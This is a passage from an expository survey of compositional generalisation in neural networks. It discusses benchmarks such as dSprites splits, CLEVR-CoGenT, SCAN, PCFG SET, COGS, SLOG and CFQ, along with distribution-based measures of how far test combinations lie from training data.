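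Montero, Ludwig and colleagues used these splits in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation* (2021) to test variational autoencoders, which compress each image into a few numbers and then reconstruct it from them. Researchers call the representation disentangled if each number tracks one property, such as horizontal position, and many hoped that this would make new combinations easy. The networks managed recombination to element but not recombination to range or extrapolation, and greater disentanglement did not help.

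Squares also appear half as often as the other shapes in the recombination-to-range training set, which could confound the results. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) removed this difference by showing the network each remaining square more often.

In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2022) trained more than 2,000 models, using 17 methods, to predict each property as a number. Their extrapolation split of dSprites withholds the two largest of six sizes, the last eight of 40 orientations, and the last seven of 32 positions in each direction. Together, these cuts leave only 32.6% of the images for training. All the models did poorly on the held-out splits, but when one property had an unfamiliar value, they still predicted the others about as well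 as before.

### When training makes a pairing look impossible

CLEVR-CoGenT tests networks on new pairings of colour and shape. It belongs to CLEVR (Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues, 2017), a set of questions about computer-drawn scenes. In condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. Condition B swaps the two palettes. Spheres can have any colour in both conditions. A network trains on condition A and then answers questions about condition B. In *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning* (2017), the best model turns each question into a short program. Its accuracy fell from 96.6% on condition A to 73.7% on condition B.

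In condition A, a blue object that isn't a sphere is always a cube. A network can therefore use colour as evidence of shape without increasing its training error, and will then classify a blue cylinder as a cube. A combination split always creates some dependence of this kind, because removing a combination of properties makes each property evidence against the other. The network has to treat the missing combination as an accident of the data rather than a fact about the world, but the training images don't show which it is.

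### More than 5,000 vision models

In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained more than 5,000 models on six image collections to find out how much of a combination must be new before networks fail. Each model had to name several properties of an image, and an answer counted only if every property was right.

Their splits have a setting c, the smallest number of relevant properties that a test image may share with its closest training image. If the properties are shape, size and colour, a split with c = 2 can withhold small blue cubes but must leave small cubes, blue cubes and small blue objects in training. With c = 1, the split withholds pairs of values too, so the network might never see a blue cube of any size. With c = 0, some values never appear in training. About 60% of the images go to training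 at every setting, so the amount of data doesn't explain the differences between the settings.

The table shows accuracy for ResNet-18, a small standard network, and for a design with a separate network for each property. Cars3D contains drawings of cars. The I-RAVEN images are single pictures from puzzles, and the networks only have to name what is in them.

| Images | Network | Familiar combinations | c = 2 | c = 1 |
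|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3D Shapes | ResNet-18 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 85.5 |
| 3D Shapes | Separate networks | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.1 |
| I-RAVEN | ResNet-18 | 100.0 | 17.5 | 11.3 |
| I-RAVEN | Separate networks | 100.0 | 96.2 | 76.1 |
| Cars3D | ResNet-18 | 92.9 | 51.0 | 33.9 |
| Cars3D | Separate networks | 94.6 | 71.3 | 46.7 |

Accuracy usually fell as c fell. The I-RAVEN result is striking because the pictures are simple and ResNet-18 named every property correctly in familiar combinations. The strict scoring may exaggerate the drop, since a network that got shape and size right but colour wrong would score zero.

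Pre-training on photographs generally lowered scores. On I-RAVEN at c = 1, the larger ResNet-101 scored 34.1% when trained from scratch and 7.7% when it started from ImageNet weights. As in earlier work by Montero and colleagues, some pairs of properties, such as shape and size, were consistently harder to recombine than others.

Separate networks helped because the one that predicts shape is not trained on the colour labels. However, using separate networks also made the model several times larger. Camposampiero and colleagues got much of the benefit by separating only the first layer and the final outputs, which made ResNet-18 between 6.4% and 16% larger and raised its average accuracy at c = 1 by about 23 points. This works only if the designers know the properties in advance and have labels for them.

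At c = 0, every model scored zero or almost zero on every collection. These scores are limited evidence about extrapolation, because the models choose among fixed labels, one for each value of a property. If a value never occurs in training, its label is never the right answer, so training only teaches the network not to choose it. Schott and colleagues avoided this problem by having networks output numbers, which can be larger than any in the training data.

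### Straight lines outside the training range

We can work out what happens to such numbers far outside the training range for one common kind of network, built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, or r(z) = max(0, z). Its graph is two straight lines joined at a bend. A network that combines a finite number of these units by weighted sums also has a graph made of straight pieces, with a finite number of bends along any line through the input space. Past the last bend, every unit stays either on or off, so the output follows a straight line.

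Suppose the task is to learn x² from examples between −1 and 1. The following network does this well for positive x:

f(x) = 0.1 r(x) + 0.2 [r(x − 0.1) + r(x − 0.2) + … + r(x − 0.9)]

Ten mirror-image units do the same for negative x. The network is exact at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and is off by at most 0.0025 between these points. After the last bend, at 0.9, all ten units for positive x are on, so the slope stays at 0.1 + 9 × 0.2 = 1.9.

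| x | x² | f(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.3025 | 0.305 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 18.1 |

Adding units doesn't solve the problem. If the bends move closer together, the fit between −1 and 1 improves and the final slope approaches 2, the slope of x² at 1. The prediction at 3 then approaches 5, still far from the correct value of 9.

This network is built by hand, and a trained one could have bends beyond 1, where no training example constrains them. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that when very wide networks with one hidden layer are trained by gradient descent, under standard simplifying assumptions, their outputs approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. Such networks can extrapolate correctly if the true function is linear and the training data cover enough directions, but they can't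 extrapolate x² correctly.

The argument shows that a close fit inside the training range barely constrains what happens outside it. It doesn't fully explain WReN's failure in the extrapolation regime, because the withheld shades and sizes were only moderately outside the training range and the model had to choose an option rather than output a value.

Networks extrapolate more easily when the correct answer doesn't depend on the variable whose test values fall outside the training range. Ito, Dan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Generalization Capacity of Neural Networks During Generic Multimodal Reasoning*, trained networks to answer questions such as whether a grid contains an orange "t". The training grids had one to five irrelevant objects, and the test grids had up to 40. Networks with cross-attention, in which the question determines how much weight each object gets, did very well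 on the crowded grids, while most of the others got much worse as the number of irrelevant objects rose from 10 to 20. The task only required ignoring more objects, whereas arithmetic with larger numbers also requires producing larger answers.

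## Can a network apply a known rule to a new word or a new sentence structure?

The picture experiments withheld combinations of visible properties, such as blue cylinders. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about sentences, and researchers can withhold combinations of words in the same way. Someone who knows what "run" and "run twice" mean, and then learns "jump", also understands "jump twice". Lake and Baroni built the SCAN benchmark in *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018) to test whether neural networks generalise like this.

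### Translating commands into actions

SCAN consists of 20,910 commands in simplified English, each with exactly one correct sequence of actions. The commands use 13 words and the answers use six actions: WALK, RUN, LOOK, JUMP, LTURN and RTURN. Take the command "jump opposite left after walk around left":

1. "After" joins two phrases and reverses their order, so the actions for "walk around left" come first.
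2. "Walk around left" means turning left and walking, four times over: LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK.
3. "Jump opposite left" means turning left twice, to face backwards, and then jumping: LTURN LTURN JUMP.
4. The full answer is these eleven actions in order. One wrong action makes the whole answer wrong.

The grammar produces 20,910 commands. It has 34 basic phrases: four bare verbs ("walk", "run", "look" and "jump"), ten phrases with a plain direction (such as "jump left" or "turn left"), ten with "opposite" and ten with "around". Each can be used alone or followed by "twice" or "thrice", which makes 102. Joining any two of these with "and" or "after" gives another 2 × 102 × 102 = 20,808.

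Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks in 180 configurations. In each, an encoder reads the command word by word and turns it into a list of numbers, and a decoder produces the actions one at a time. Some configurations also had attention, which lets the decoder weight the words of the command differently at each step. The table gives the best result on each split.

| Split | Training set | Test set | Best accuracy (%) |
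|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 80% of all commands | The other 20% | 99.8 |
| Length | 16,990 commands with up to 22 actions | 3,920 commands with 24 to 48 actions | 20.8 |
| "Turn left" | "Turn left" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands containing "turn left" | 90.3 |
| "Jump" | "Jump" alone, and all commands without it | Longer commands containing "jump" | 1.2 |

On the random split, the networks needed little data. One reached about 54% accuracy when trained on 2% of the commands and about 93% when trained on 4%. But 2% is about 418 commands, nearly all made of two phrases, so each of the 102 phrases appears about eight times in training. The network mostly had to join two phrases it had already seen in training.

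Networks did poorly on the length split partly because the decoder stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced it to continue until its answer had the correct length, the best network's accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%. With this help, it got about 96% of the 24-action commands right, but only 23% of those with 48 actions.

The length split also withholds some combinations of words from training. "Jump around left thrice" takes 24 actions, so every command that combines one of the four bare verbs with "around" and "thrice" is in the test set. A count through the grammar gives 3,144 such commands among the 3,920 in the test set, or 80%. In training, "around" and "thrice" occur together only with "turn". A low score on this split is therefore partly a failure on new combinations.

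### Why "turn left" worked and "jump" didn't

Both verb splits show the network one command only by itself in training and then test it in longer commands, yet the best scores were 90.3% for "turn left" and 1.2% for "jump". The splits differ in their training answers. The action LTURN appears throughout the training set in answers to other commands, such as "walk left", which becomes LTURN WALK, so the decoder is trained on many examples of LTURN in longer sequences. JUMP appears in training only as the one-word answer to "jump".

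Lake and Baroni also compared the network's internal representations of commands, using a similarity score on which 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The closest command to "run" was "look", at 0.73, while the closest to "jump" was "run", at 0.15. The network had not grouped "jump" with the other verbs, so what it had learned about "run twice" did not carry over to "jump".

The network did well with "turn left", but its errors were odd. In a typical run, it made 45 errors, all on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to another phrase. It handled "jump right and turn left twice" correctly but failed on "jump right and turn left", which is hard to imagine a person doing.

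The "jump" split is arguably unfair. Russin, Jo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* that "jump" never occurs with an adverb in training, so a learner could reasonably conclude that "jump twice" is not a valid command. The colour-and-shape tests had the same problem with blue cylinders. Lake and Baroni concede that a network may lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. To test this, they added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. Accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands was 38.3% with 8 added commands, 77.8% with 16 and 88.4% with 32.

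This answers part of the objection. A learner that already has a category of verbs, and only needs to know whether "jump" belongs to it, should need no more than eight examples of "jump" behaving like the other verbs. The gradual improvement looks more like accumulating evidence about "jump" in particular.

### New combinations of familiar words

The "jump" split requires a network to learn a new word from minimal exposure and then combine it with others. Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018), in *Rearranging the Familiar*, removed the need to learn a new word by holding out only combinations of words that each occur often in training. They used the recurrent network that had done best overall in the original experiments.

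| Held out of training | Still in training, for example | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "Jump around right" | "Walk around right", "jump around left" | 98.4 |
| Any verb + "right" | "Jump left", "walk around right" | 23.5 |
| Any verb + "opposite right" | "Jump opposite left", "walk right" | 47.6 |
| Any verb + "around right" | "Jump around left", "walk right" | 2.5 |

The contrast between the first and last rows is the main result. The network extended "around right" to a fourth verb almost perfectly when training included it with the other three, but when training never included "around right", the network could not infer it from "around left" and the many other commands in which "left" and "right" behave as mirror images. The second row shows that length is not the whole explanation, because "jump right" is shorter than most of the training commands.

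Loula and colleagues then added examples of "around right" with a single verb. About 1,100 of these commands were enough for nearly perfect transfer to "jump". With 64 commands, accuracy was about 70%, and it peaked with 512. The network can therefore generalise a pattern from one verb to another, but it has to see the pattern first and needs hundreds of examples to apply it reliably.

### A simple strategy that SCAN rewards

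Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018), in *Jump to better conclusions*, argued that a high score on SCAN doesn't necessarily show strong generalisation. A network can translate most SCAN commands by moving a pointer along the words and counting repetitions, without keeping track of what it has already produced, which it would need to do to translate real sentences.

Bastings and colleagues tested this by cutting the connection that feeds each action back into the decoder. They also built a reversed data set, NACS, in which the network receives the actions and must produce a command. Several commands can be correct for the same actions. For example, four left turns can be "turn around left" or "turn opposite left twice", and the network must track which one it has started producing. They accepted any command that produces the given actions.

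The table shows accuracy in per cent for a recurrent network with attention, with and without the feedback connection.

| Split | SCAN, with | SCAN, without | NACS, with | NACS, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 51.2 |
| Length | 18.1 | 17.8 | 17.2 | 2.0 |
| "Turn left" | 59.1 | 90.8 | 55.9 | 16.9 |
| "Jump" | 12.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "Jump", with 8 longer examples in training | 88.0 | 99.0 | 21.9 | 3.2 |

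Removing the feedback connection raised the "turn left" score on SCAN by more than 30 points and lowered it on NACS by almost 40. A researcher who used only SCAN would have preferred the network without that connection. The last row also weakens Lake and Baroni's follow-up result. With attention and a validation set to decide when to stop training, the network scored 88.0% instead of 38.3% when given eight longer "jump" commands. On NACS, it scored only 21.9% with the same eight.

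A small translation experiment had a similar result. Lake and Baroni added the sentence "I am daxy", with an invented adjective, to a set of English–French sentence pairs. Their network then translated one of eight new "daxy" sentences correctly. Bastings and colleagues got 70.8% right with attention and a better choice of when to stop training.

### Five tests on one artificial language

In *Compositionality decomposed*, Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019) ran five separate tests because a single score on SCAN can't show which part of composition a network lacks. The tests use PCFG SET, a task in which every input is an instruction for editing strings of letters. In "append swap F G H , repeat I J", the function "swap" exchanges the first and last letters to give H G F, "repeat" gives I J I J, and "append" joins the results into H G F I J I J. Functions can be nested to any depth, and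 Hupkes and colleagues matched the lengths and depths of the instructions to those of English sentences.

They compared a recurrent network, a convolutional network and a Transformer. The convolutional network combines neighbouring words layer by layer, while the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses attention to relate all the words to each other. All scores are percentages.

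| Test | Procedure | Recurrent | Convolutional | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | New instructions of the same kind as in training | 79 | 85 | 92 |
| Systematicity | Hold out four pairs of adjacent functions, such as "swap repeat" | 53 | 56 | 72 |
| Productivity | Train on up to 8 functions, test on 9 to 35 | 30 | 31 | 50 |
| Substitutivity, common synonym | Replace a function by an equally frequent synonym | 80 | 95 | 98 |
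| Substitutivity, rare synonym | The same, but the synonym occurs only in one-function instructions | 60 | 58 | 90 |
| Localism | Compare the answer to a whole instruction with the answer worked out step by step | 46 | 59 | 54 |
| Overgeneralisation | Add exceptions and count how often the network follows the rule instead | 68 | 79 | 88 |

The substitutivity and localism rows show how often two answers agree, whether or not they are correct. The overgeneralisation row shows the share of exceptions for which the network gave the regular answer, measured at the point in training when that share was highest.

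The localism test revealed a weakness that the ordinary test set had missed. A network might correctly answer "reverse echo A B C D E", where "echo" repeats the last letter, but fail on "reverse A B C D E E", although the second is the first with one step already done. The strings in training had at most five letters. When Hupkes and colleagues tested single functions on longer strings, the recurrent network's accuracy immediately fell to zero, while the other two networks kept some accuracy for a few more letters. The recurrent network had apparently learned to reverse strings of each length from two to five letters separately, rather than learning a general rule for reversing strings of any length.

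The overgeneralisation test, however, gives some evidence that networks can apply known rules to a new combination. Hupkes and colleagues changed the meaning of four pairs of functions, so that "echo remove_first A , B C" produced A B C instead of the regular B C C. The regular meaning of these pairs never occurred in training, so a network that produced it must have composed it from the two functions. The Transformer did so for 88% of the exceptions at its peak, before it began to learn them individually. This happened only when exceptions were rare. When they made up 0.5% of a function's occurrences, the networks hardly overgeneralised.

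Hupkes and colleagues didn't tune the networks, and they warn against treating the scores as general facts about the three designs. The differences between tests matter more than how the designs rank. The same Transformer could look almost fully compositional or fail half the time, depending on which aspect of composition a test measured.

### New words and new structures in English

SCAN and PCFG SET cover little of the grammar of a natural language. *COGS* (Kim and Linzen, 2020) covers a larger fragment of English. The network must translate each sentence into a logical form that represents its meaning. For "A cat smiled", the logical form is cat(x₁) AND smile.agent(x₂, x₁). This means that x₁ is a cat and x₂ is an event of smiling whose agent is x₁. The subscripts are word positions, counted from zero.

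The COGS training set has 24,155 examples. A separate generalisation set has 1,000 examples for each of 21 cases, which fall into two groups.

In 18 lexical cases, the test puts a familiar word in a familiar structure, but the two never appear together in training. "Hedgehog" occurs in training only as a subject, as in "A hedgehog ate the cake", and the test uses it as an object, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Other cases use a verb in the passive that appears in training only in the active, or use a name in a sentence when it appears in training only in isolation.

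In three structural cases, the arrangement of the sentence is itself new:

- A phrase such as "on the plate" modifies only objects in training ("Noah ate the cake on the plate") and modifies a subject in the test ("The cake on the table burned").
- Clauses such as "Emma said that Noah knew that the cat danced" nest up to two deep in training and between 3 and 12 deep in the test.
- Phrases such as "the ball in the bottle on the table" do the same.

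Kim and Linzen's networks scored between 96% and 99% on new sentences of the same kind as the training data. On the generalisation set, a Transformer averaged 35% and two recurrent networks averaged 32% and 16%, with large differences between runs. All three scored at or near zero on new sentence structures. Making the Transformer five times larger didn't help. Training on 100 examples of each critical word instead of one helped considerably, but only with new words.

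Later models mostly solved the lexical cases but not the structural ones. *ReCOGS* (Wu, Manning and Potts, 2023) collected results for nine models. Their average lexical scores were as high as 99%, but all nine scored 0% when a phrase moved from object to subject. T5, a language model Google trained on a large amount of web text, scored 97% on the lexical cases and 0%, 0% and 9% on the three structural ones. Better training settings alone had raised one Transformer's overall score from 35% to 81% without improving its structural scores.

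A model that handles every new word but no new structure still scores 18/21, or 86%, on COGS, so the overall score hides its failure on new structures. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) describes the lexical cases as learning to fill fixed templates. This explains why they are so much easier than the structural cases, which have no template to fill.

How far the training data justify the structural generalisations is debatable. A learner that only sees modifiers on objects could adopt a rule that allows them only on objects, without contradicting the data. Kim and Linzen reply that children probably don't hear modifiers in every position either, yet they learn that any noun phrase can have one. This supports using COGS to compare networks with people, although people have far more experience of language than a network trained only on COGS. It is a weaker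 argument for calling a network's failure an error of reasoning.

The format of the answers also affects accuracy. Wu and colleagues deleted the redundant "x _" from the variable names in the answers, which did not change their meaning, and retrained a Transformer. Its accuracy on sentences whose object is a proper name seen in training only in isolation rose from 62% to 81%.

### What raised the scores

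A learner that treats verbs as interchangeable has an advantage on the "jump" split. Researchers have built that assumption into the network's design, training examples, training procedure or instructions.

Russin and colleagues put it in the design. Their network, Syntactic Attention, processes each command in two streams. One turns each word into a list of numbers m that depends only on that word. The other reads the surrounding words and decides how much weight α each word should get at each step of the answer. The next action depends only on the weighted sum of the first stream's output:

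d_i = Σ_j α_ij m_j

Here i counts the actions and j the words. The second stream can learn from "walk twice" to put its weight on the first word for two steps. It can then do the same for "jump twice", while the first stream translates "jump" as JUMP. The network handles a word's meaning separately from where its translation goes in the output, so it only has to learn the meaning of a new verb.

Over 25 runs, the network's median accuracy on the "jump" split was 91.0% and its mean was 78.4%, so some runs failed badly. The best earlier result was 69.2%, from a convolutional network. Performance fell when Russin and colleagues let the first stream also use neighbouring words, which supports their explanation. On the length split, the network scored only 15.2%, no better than ordinary networks.

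Data recombination builds into the training set the assumption that fragments found in the same context are interchangeable. In *Good-Enough Compositional Data Augmentation*, Andreas (2020) found such fragments and swapped them elsewhere to create new examples. "Walk" and "jump" both occur as complete commands, for instance, so "walk twice" can yield "jump twice" with the answer JUMP JUMP. This cut the error rate on SCAN's diagnostic splits by up to 87%. But the network then trains on the combinations that the split was meant to withhold, so the augmentation procedure does most of the composing.

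Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, used meta-learning to train a Transformer on a long series of small tasks. Each task includes a few worked examples in the input, and word meanings change between tasks, so "jump" might mean WALK in one task and RUN in another. The network can't rely on meanings stored in its weights, so it has to infer each word's meaning from the examples and combine it with the others. It can do the same when the examples show that "jump" means JUMP.

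Lake and Baroni compared this network with people who had learned invented words for sequences of coloured circles from 14 examples. When interpreting new phrases, the participants gave the answer required by the rules about 80% of the time, and the network's rate was similar. Lake and Baroni present this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had claimed that nothing in the design of a network guarantees systematicity. The result shows that a standard network can behave systematically, but only after training on tasks designed to reward systematic behaviour. Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim remains true.

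Like earlier methods, this one fails on new sentence structures. *Exploring Compositional Generalization (in COGS/ReCOGS_pos) by Transformers using Restricted Access Sequence Processing* (2025) reports that it scores over 99% on the lexical cases of COGS and 0% on the structural ones.

Large language models may acquire a similar ability without such tasks. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that both a meta-trained network and language models trained on large amounts of text can generalise compositionally from examples in the input, even where ordinary training of the weights fails. It is less clear why learning to predict the next word should produce this ability. One suggestion is that combining new concepts on the spot helps to predict some of the text, much as it helps with the designed tasks.

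Prompting by decomposition relies on this ability. *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) put 14 worked examples in the prompt of a version of GPT-3 trained on code, without training it further. The model broke each long command into shorter ones and translated them from easiest to hardest. Each answer was added to the input for the next command, so the model had already translated "jump around left" when it reached "jump around left thrice". It got at least 99% on every SCAN split, including length. When the examples instead showed the reasoning in a single pass, it got about 16%.

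The length split is easy in this form because each step is short. But people who knew the rules wrote the worked examples, which show how to divide a command and what the words mean. The result shows that the model could apply a procedure it had been given, whereas Lake and Baroni had tested whether a network could find one.

The equivalent results on COGS are harder to interpret. In 2023, Drozdov and colleagues tested GPT-3 with a simplified output format that has no variables, and models score much better with this format. Wu and colleagues object that it loses part of the meaning. It represents "A zebra needs to walk" in the same way as "A zebra needs a zebra to walk", even though the second zebra could be a different animal.

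### SCAN and COGS in 2025 and 2026

Decomposition prompting nearly solved SCAN's original splits in 2022, so those splits can no longer distinguish strong language models from one another. SCAN is still useful for comparing small networks trained from scratch, including on later splits that maximise the difference between training and test combinations.

Research on COGS now focuses on new sentence structures. *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (2026) notes that only three of the 21 cases test them, and describes SLOG, a 2023 extension with 17 more structural categories, as the current standard. Wei (2026), in *Structural Generalization on SLOG without Hand-Written Rules*, compared five systems on SLOG. The AM-Parser uses a neural network to assign a grammatical type to each word and hand-written algebra to combine the types. Wei's own system learns the combining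 step, in which it repeatedly updates each word's state from its neighbours' states. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Test sentences | Transformer from scratch | T5 | LLaMA | AM-Parser | Wei's system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases nested 5–12 deep | 13.1 | 16.6 | 20.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Prepositional phrase modifying an indirect object | 42.5 | 53.8 | 71.2 | 90.4 | 100.0 |
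| Prepositional phrase modifying a subject | 0.0 | 0.8 | 28.9 | 57.6 | 0.0 |
| All 17 categories | 27.1 | 40.6 | 40.1 | 70.8 | 67.3 |

The T5 and LLaMA scores come from the original SLOG experiments, so those models are several generations old. The two systems that use grammatical types did best, but Wei's still depends on a grammar that people designed, because it is trained to predict types from a set of 24 that he derived from the correct logical forms.

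Wei found that a middling score can combine perfect success on one kind of question with complete failure on the rest. Of 1,000 questions with modified nouns, his system got 41.4% right, answering all 414 questions of one structure and none of the other 586. It succeeded on "Who cleaned a cake beside a car?", where the verb keeps its object as in an ordinary statement. It failed on questions such as "What did a mouse award to a girl?", where the verb's object moves to the front and the verb needs a type that it never has in training. The failures with modified subjects have a similar cause, since every modifier in the training set comes after the verb.

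Two further papers also locate the difficulty in sentence structure. *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework* (2026) checks mechanically, without training a model, which COGS test sentences fit a sentence template from the training set with a permitted word in each slot. The sentences that don't fit fail mostly because the training set lacks the template, not the words. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) discusses a program that generalises correctly on part of COGS, but its designers supplied the grammar of the input language and a parser.

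The 2025 paper on restricted access sequence processing argues that Transformers can nonetheless handle the structural cases. It uses RASP, a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a Transformer, to argue that suitable weights exist for the whole task. If so, the zero scores on COGS occur because training doesn't find those weights, and a larger or differently shaped network would not necessarily do better.

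## How can the distance between training and test combinations be measured?

For the SCAN and COGS splits, researchers chose by hand what to withhold from training, such as longer commands with "jump". Scores on these splits are hard to compare because it is unclear whether withholding "jump" takes the test further from the training data than withholding "around right" does. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) proposed distribution-based compositionality assessment (DBCA), a method for measuring the distance between training and test data and for building splits with a chosen distance.

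### Atoms and compounds

Suppose the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" The atoms are the verbs, the names and the two question patterns. The test questions "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?" and "Who produced Inception?" use the same atoms equally often but contain new compounds, such as "who produced".

A good split in this sense keeps atom frequencies in training and test as similar as possible and makes compound frequencies as different as possible. If the atoms also differed, a low score might only mean that the test used unfamiliar words. The adversarial splits of Søgaard and colleagues don't separate atom differences from compound differences, because they maximise a distance between whole sentences.

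Keysers and colleagues generated their examples from formal rules and recorded which rules produced each one. The rules are the atoms, and combinations of rules applied to each other are the compounds. Small compounds often sit inside larger ones, so Keysers and colleagues give each compound a weight to avoid counting some combinations twice. If 8 of a compound's 10 occurrences are inside the same larger compound, its weight is 1 − 8/10 = 0.2.

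The distance comes from the Chernoff coefficient, which measures how much two distributions overlap:

C_α(P‖Q) = Σ_k p_k^α q_k^(1−α)

Here p_k is the share of atom or compound k in the training set and q_k is its share in the test set. The coefficient C is 1 if the distributions are identical and 0 if they do not overlap. The divergence is 1 − C. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

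For example, suppose there are only two compounds. The first makes up 90% of the training set and 10% of the test set, and the second makes up the rest of each, so P = (0.9, 0.1) and Q = (0.1, 0.9).

- At α = 0.5, C = √(0.9 × 0.1) + √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.6, so the divergence is 0.40.
- At α = 0.1, C = 0.9^0.1 × 0.1^0.9 + 0.1^0.1 × 0.9^0.9 ≈ 0.125 + 0.722 = 0.847, so the divergence is about 0.15.

The next table keeps the test distribution fixed and makes the second compound rarer in training.

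| Second compound's share of training | Divergence at α = 0.5 | Divergence at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.30 |
| 0.1% | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 0% | 0.68 | 0.87 |

At α = 0.1, the divergence rises slowly as the compound becomes rarer in training, then doubles when it disappears. This matches the intuition of Keysers and colleagues that whether a compound occurs in training matters more than how often. The measure is also asymmetric. If a compound makes up 90% of training and never occurs in the test, the divergence is only 0.21. Rarity in training may hurt real networks more than the measure suggests, since Loula and colleagues' network needed hundreds of examples of "around right" before it applied the phrase reliably to a new verb.

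### Building the most distant split

A greedy algorithm builds the splits by starting with empty training and test sets and adding examples to them in turn. At each step, it chooses the example that keeps both divergences closest to their targets. It can also remove examples, which reduces the risk of getting stuck with a poor split. Because it makes some choices at random, repeated runs produce different splits with similar divergences. A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split has the highest compound divergence the algorithm can reach while the atom divergence stays at or below 0.02.

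Keysers and colleagues applied this to SCAN and to their own data set, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). CFQ has 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them. The network must translate each question into a query, written in the language SPARQL, that retrieves the answer from the Freebase database. Placeholders such as M0 replace the names. For "Did a male film director edit and direct M0 and M1?", the query checks whether anyone meets five conditions: being male, editing M0, editing M1, directing M0 and directing M1. CFQ uses 443 rules, compared with 38 for SCAN.

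The table compares the compound divergence of MCD splits with that of simpler splits. A pattern is what remains of a question, command or answer after merging similar words, for instance by treating all verbs as the same.

| What the test set contains | CFQ | SCAN |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 0.000 | 0.047 |
| New question or command patterns | 0.005 | 0.240 |
| New answer patterns | 0.008 | 0.221 |
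| Longer questions or commands | 0.062 | 0.380 |
| Longer answers | 0.176 | 0.437 |
| MCD | 0.694–0.713 | 0.734–0.736 |

Withholding whole question patterns hardly changes the compounds in CFQ, because a new pattern consists mostly of familiar fragments. SCAN's length split has a fairly high divergence, which fits the earlier count that 80% of its test commands combine a verb with "around" and "thrice". If the compounds shared by both sets have the same relative frequencies in each, a divergence of 0.7 means that roughly 70% of the test compounds, by weight, never occur in training. Yet the difference is hard to see in the 20 random training questions and 20 random test questions that Keysers and colleagues printed from one MCD split.

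### How well divergence predicts accuracy

Keysers and colleagues trained three networks on about 96,000 CFQ questions or 8,000 SCAN commands. The Universal Transformer is a Transformer that applies the same layer repeatedly. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, MCD | SCAN, random | SCAN, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
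| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

They also built splits with divergences at steps of 0.1 between zero and the maximum. On CFQ, accuracy fell as divergence rose. On SCAN, accuracy stayed close to 100% up to a divergence of about 0.2 and then fell.

Across the CFQ splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy (measured by R²), while the ratio of training length to test length accounted for only 11% to 22%. This comparison somewhat favours divergence, because most of the splits were designed to vary divergence, and length varied only as a side effect. Length seems to matter by itself, since on the split with longer answers, networks did worse than its divergence would predict.

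The method also helps to explain the very low scores on the older "jump" split. This split has an atom divergence of 0.08, four times the limit for an MCD split, because "jump" is much rarer in the training data than in the test data. The low scores therefore reflect an unfamiliar word as well as unfamiliar combinations.

The most common error on CFQ was leaving out part of the query. In every run, all three networks got the question about the male film director wrong. One typical answer left out the condition that he edited M1. The training set had 1,432 questions of the form "Did someone edit and direct something?" and 909 of the form "Did someone edit this and that?", with various verbs, but none that joined both verbs and objects. Keysers and colleagues argue that a compositional learner should be able to combine the two forms.

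### More data, pretraining and prompting

Tsarkov, Tihon and colleagues (2020), in *-CFQ*, tested whether more training data would close the gap. They generated up to 9.9 million questions and trained Transformers on between 10,000 and nearly 900,000 of them, keeping network size and the number of training steps fixed. Even with the most training data, the error rate at a moderate divergence of 0.2 was about ten times that on a random split.

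On random splits, the error rate levelled off at around 100,000 to 300,000 examples, but at high divergence it was still falling at the largest training sizes. Keysers and colleagues had seen the gains from more data flatten at about 80,000 questions and suggested that more data might not be enough. In the longer experiment, the gains continued, though a fixed amount of computation may have limited them.

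Tsarkov and colleagues also enlarged the grammar from 412 rules to 799, which roughly tripled the lowest error rate the Transformer reached on random splits. New sentence structures raised the error rate more than new vocabulary did, even though the vocabulary added many more possible questions. Results on COGS showed a similar contrast between new words and new structures.

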